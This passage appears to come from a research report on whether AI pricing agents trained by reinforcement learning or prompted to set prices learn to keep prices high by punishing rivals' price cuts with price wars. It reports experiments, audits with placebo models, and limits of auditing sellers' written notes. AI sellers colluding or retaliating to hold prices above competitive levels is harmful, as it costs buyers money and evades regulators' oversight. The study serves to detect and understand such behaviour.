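One reason is that a model can match a price just by repeating a number from its prompt, while starting a price war requires a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. To test how readily models copy numbers, the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, a price low enough to count as a price war. Of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B sellers, 16 then opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97% of sessions, and 12 kept charging it instead of the price they had learned. But they charged it whether or not anyone had cheated, so they were following the number rather than punishing their rival.

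To test whether the seller was unable to learn to start price wars or had tried them too little to learn, the researchers replaced one in ten of its responses to cheating with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen that price itself. By the end of each of four training runs, price wars made up between 30% and 58% of the seller's own responses. In the first of these runs, the program cheated 2.4 times per session, compared with 6.8 without the forced wars. When the researchers forced the same kind of war but excluded it from the training update, the seller did not learn it.

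Sellers that had learned the price war didn't always use it. In three of the four runs, copies of the seller started a price war only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. Once their prices had settled at 2.00, they matched a 10% cut for one period, and the cut was profitable. Only the copies from the second run answered such cuts with a price war.

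Q-learners found the price war without help. They charge random prices at first, so they eventually try every strategy. After three million periods, about thirty times as much experience as the language models had, 49 of 50 Q-learners answered at least a tenth of the times the program cheated with a price war. With roughly as much experience as the language models, only one in 50 did so at all. A language model starts with strong tendencies that speed up learning but can also keep it from trying a more profitable strategy.

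### Other models and other rivals

The researchers repeated the training against the cheating program with other models and with PPO. In the table, a pair charges high prices if its price index is at least 0.5, and enforces them if it also responds to a 10% price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

| Sellers and their training | Runs | High prices | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, tit-for-tat program | 3 | 3 | 0 |
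| Qwen3-0.6B, cheating program | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheating program, PPO | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Larger Qwen3 models, cheating program | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, cheating program | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, other cheating programs | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheating program, forced price wars | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q-learners, cheating program | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Enforcement appeared in two model families and with two training methods, so it wasn't limited to one set-up. But there were so few runs that its frequency is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the main set-up is 14% to 79%. One of the three PPO results also disappeared in a repeat test.

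The results depend on how the program cheats. When it cheated in 80% of periods instead of 50%, the sellers gave up on high prices and charged the competitive price, even where matching the cuts would have earned 16% more. To deter the original program, the seller had to go well below the competitive price, and a price slightly too high had no effect. A rival that responded gradually might make punishment easier to discover.

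Some of the high prices also depended on the scale of the currency. When the researchers multiplied prices by ten, two of the seven Qwen3-0.6B pairs with high prices and two of the three PPO pairs dropped to about the competitive level or below. The third PPO pair fell below the cut-off for high prices. Companies would usually train a seller on real or simulated buyers and competitors, not on a program written to cheat half the time. The study shows that own-profit training can produce enforcement, but not how often commercial training would.

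A further experiment suggests that enforcement may weaken when training partners change. The researchers trained the first cheater-trained seller in self-play for another 50 updates. Every attempt in a group now earned the same reward, so profits no longer guided the training. The seller still copied a price cut at first, but prices recovered sooner and a 10% cut became slightly profitable.

### The same audit on prompted models

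Tran and Yu also audited nine models that they had only prompted to set prices. With Tran and Yu's own prompt, six open models ended with average price indexes between 0.26 and 2.02. Most of these high prices came from a bias toward certain numbers as prices, since the change of currency moved the index in six of seven tests. In response to a price cut, Qwen3-32B lowered its own price by more than a selfish best reply would, but so did its myopic placebo.

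Given the profit prompt from the experiments by Fish and colleagues, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b charged close to the competitive price. A placebo version of gpt-oss-20b also tended to charge less after its rival did, even though it had been told to ignore the future. Fish and colleagues had treated this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but the placebo shows that it can appear without either.

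GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, was the only prompted model that appeared to punish price cuts. At high reasoning effort, it matched a 10% cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a selfish best reply. Its myopic placebo did not match the cut. However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. In the other six, prices settled above the monopoly level, settled low, differed between the sellers or were still falling after 100 periods.

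The GPT-5.2 sellers earned on average 14% more than the competitive profit, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Fish and colleagues' longer runs with the same model, sellers earned about 22% more. The audit also could not establish whether the price cut made or lost money, so the evidence of enforcement is based on the size of the response.

In the trading market, the researchers found no sign of punishment by models they had not told to punish. Only two of 140 tests showed a statistically significant response, fewer than the about three expected by chance. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model they tested only in this market, traded almost exactly as the competitive equilibrium predicts.

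### What models write and what they do

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its replies, and open models did so in up to 16% of theirs. The open models did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. In the trading market, Qwen3-8B traders could send each other one message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat. The traders also did not react when one of them was forced to deviate.

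Fish and colleagues showed that planting a worry about price wars raises a seller's next price, but a seller with that worry does not necessarily retaliate. A regulator who searched sellers' notes for talk of retaliation would therefore flag many sellers that do not enforce high prices. The search could also miss a seller that copies prices, as the cheater-trained models did.

### Rewards that include the rival or the buyers

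No published experiment appears to have compared language-model sellers trained by reinforcement learning to maximize their own profit with sellers trained on joint profit or on a reward that counts buyers' gains.

In the closest work, Tian changed only the sellers' prompts, and Lu and colleagues trained rational and moral sellers by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Neither kind of seller put any direct weight on the rival's profit or on buyers. When Lu and colleagues paired one of each under the long-run profit prompt, the rational seller earned more.

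The demand formula gives predictions that such an experiment could test. The table shows, for each of four rewards, the price at which neither seller could increase its reward in a one-round game by changing only its own price.

| Reward | λ | μ | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Both sellers' profits | 1 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Both sellers' profits and half of buyers' gains | 1 | 0.5 | 1.77 |
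| Both sellers' profits and all of buyers' gains | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the simpler two-seller market described earlier, a μ of 0.5 was enough to cancel the effect of a shared reward. In this market it removes only about a third of the price increase, and bringing the price back to 1.47 would take a μ of about 0.89. A designer therefore could not safely copy the weight from one market to another.

As in that simpler market, testing only for punishment would not flag sellers with a shared reward. If one seller at 1.93 cut its price by 10% and its partner expected the cut to last, the partner would maximise their joint profit by lowering its own price by only about 3 cents, or roughly 0.17 of the first seller's cut. Many best replies by sellers maximising only their own profit are more than twice as large.
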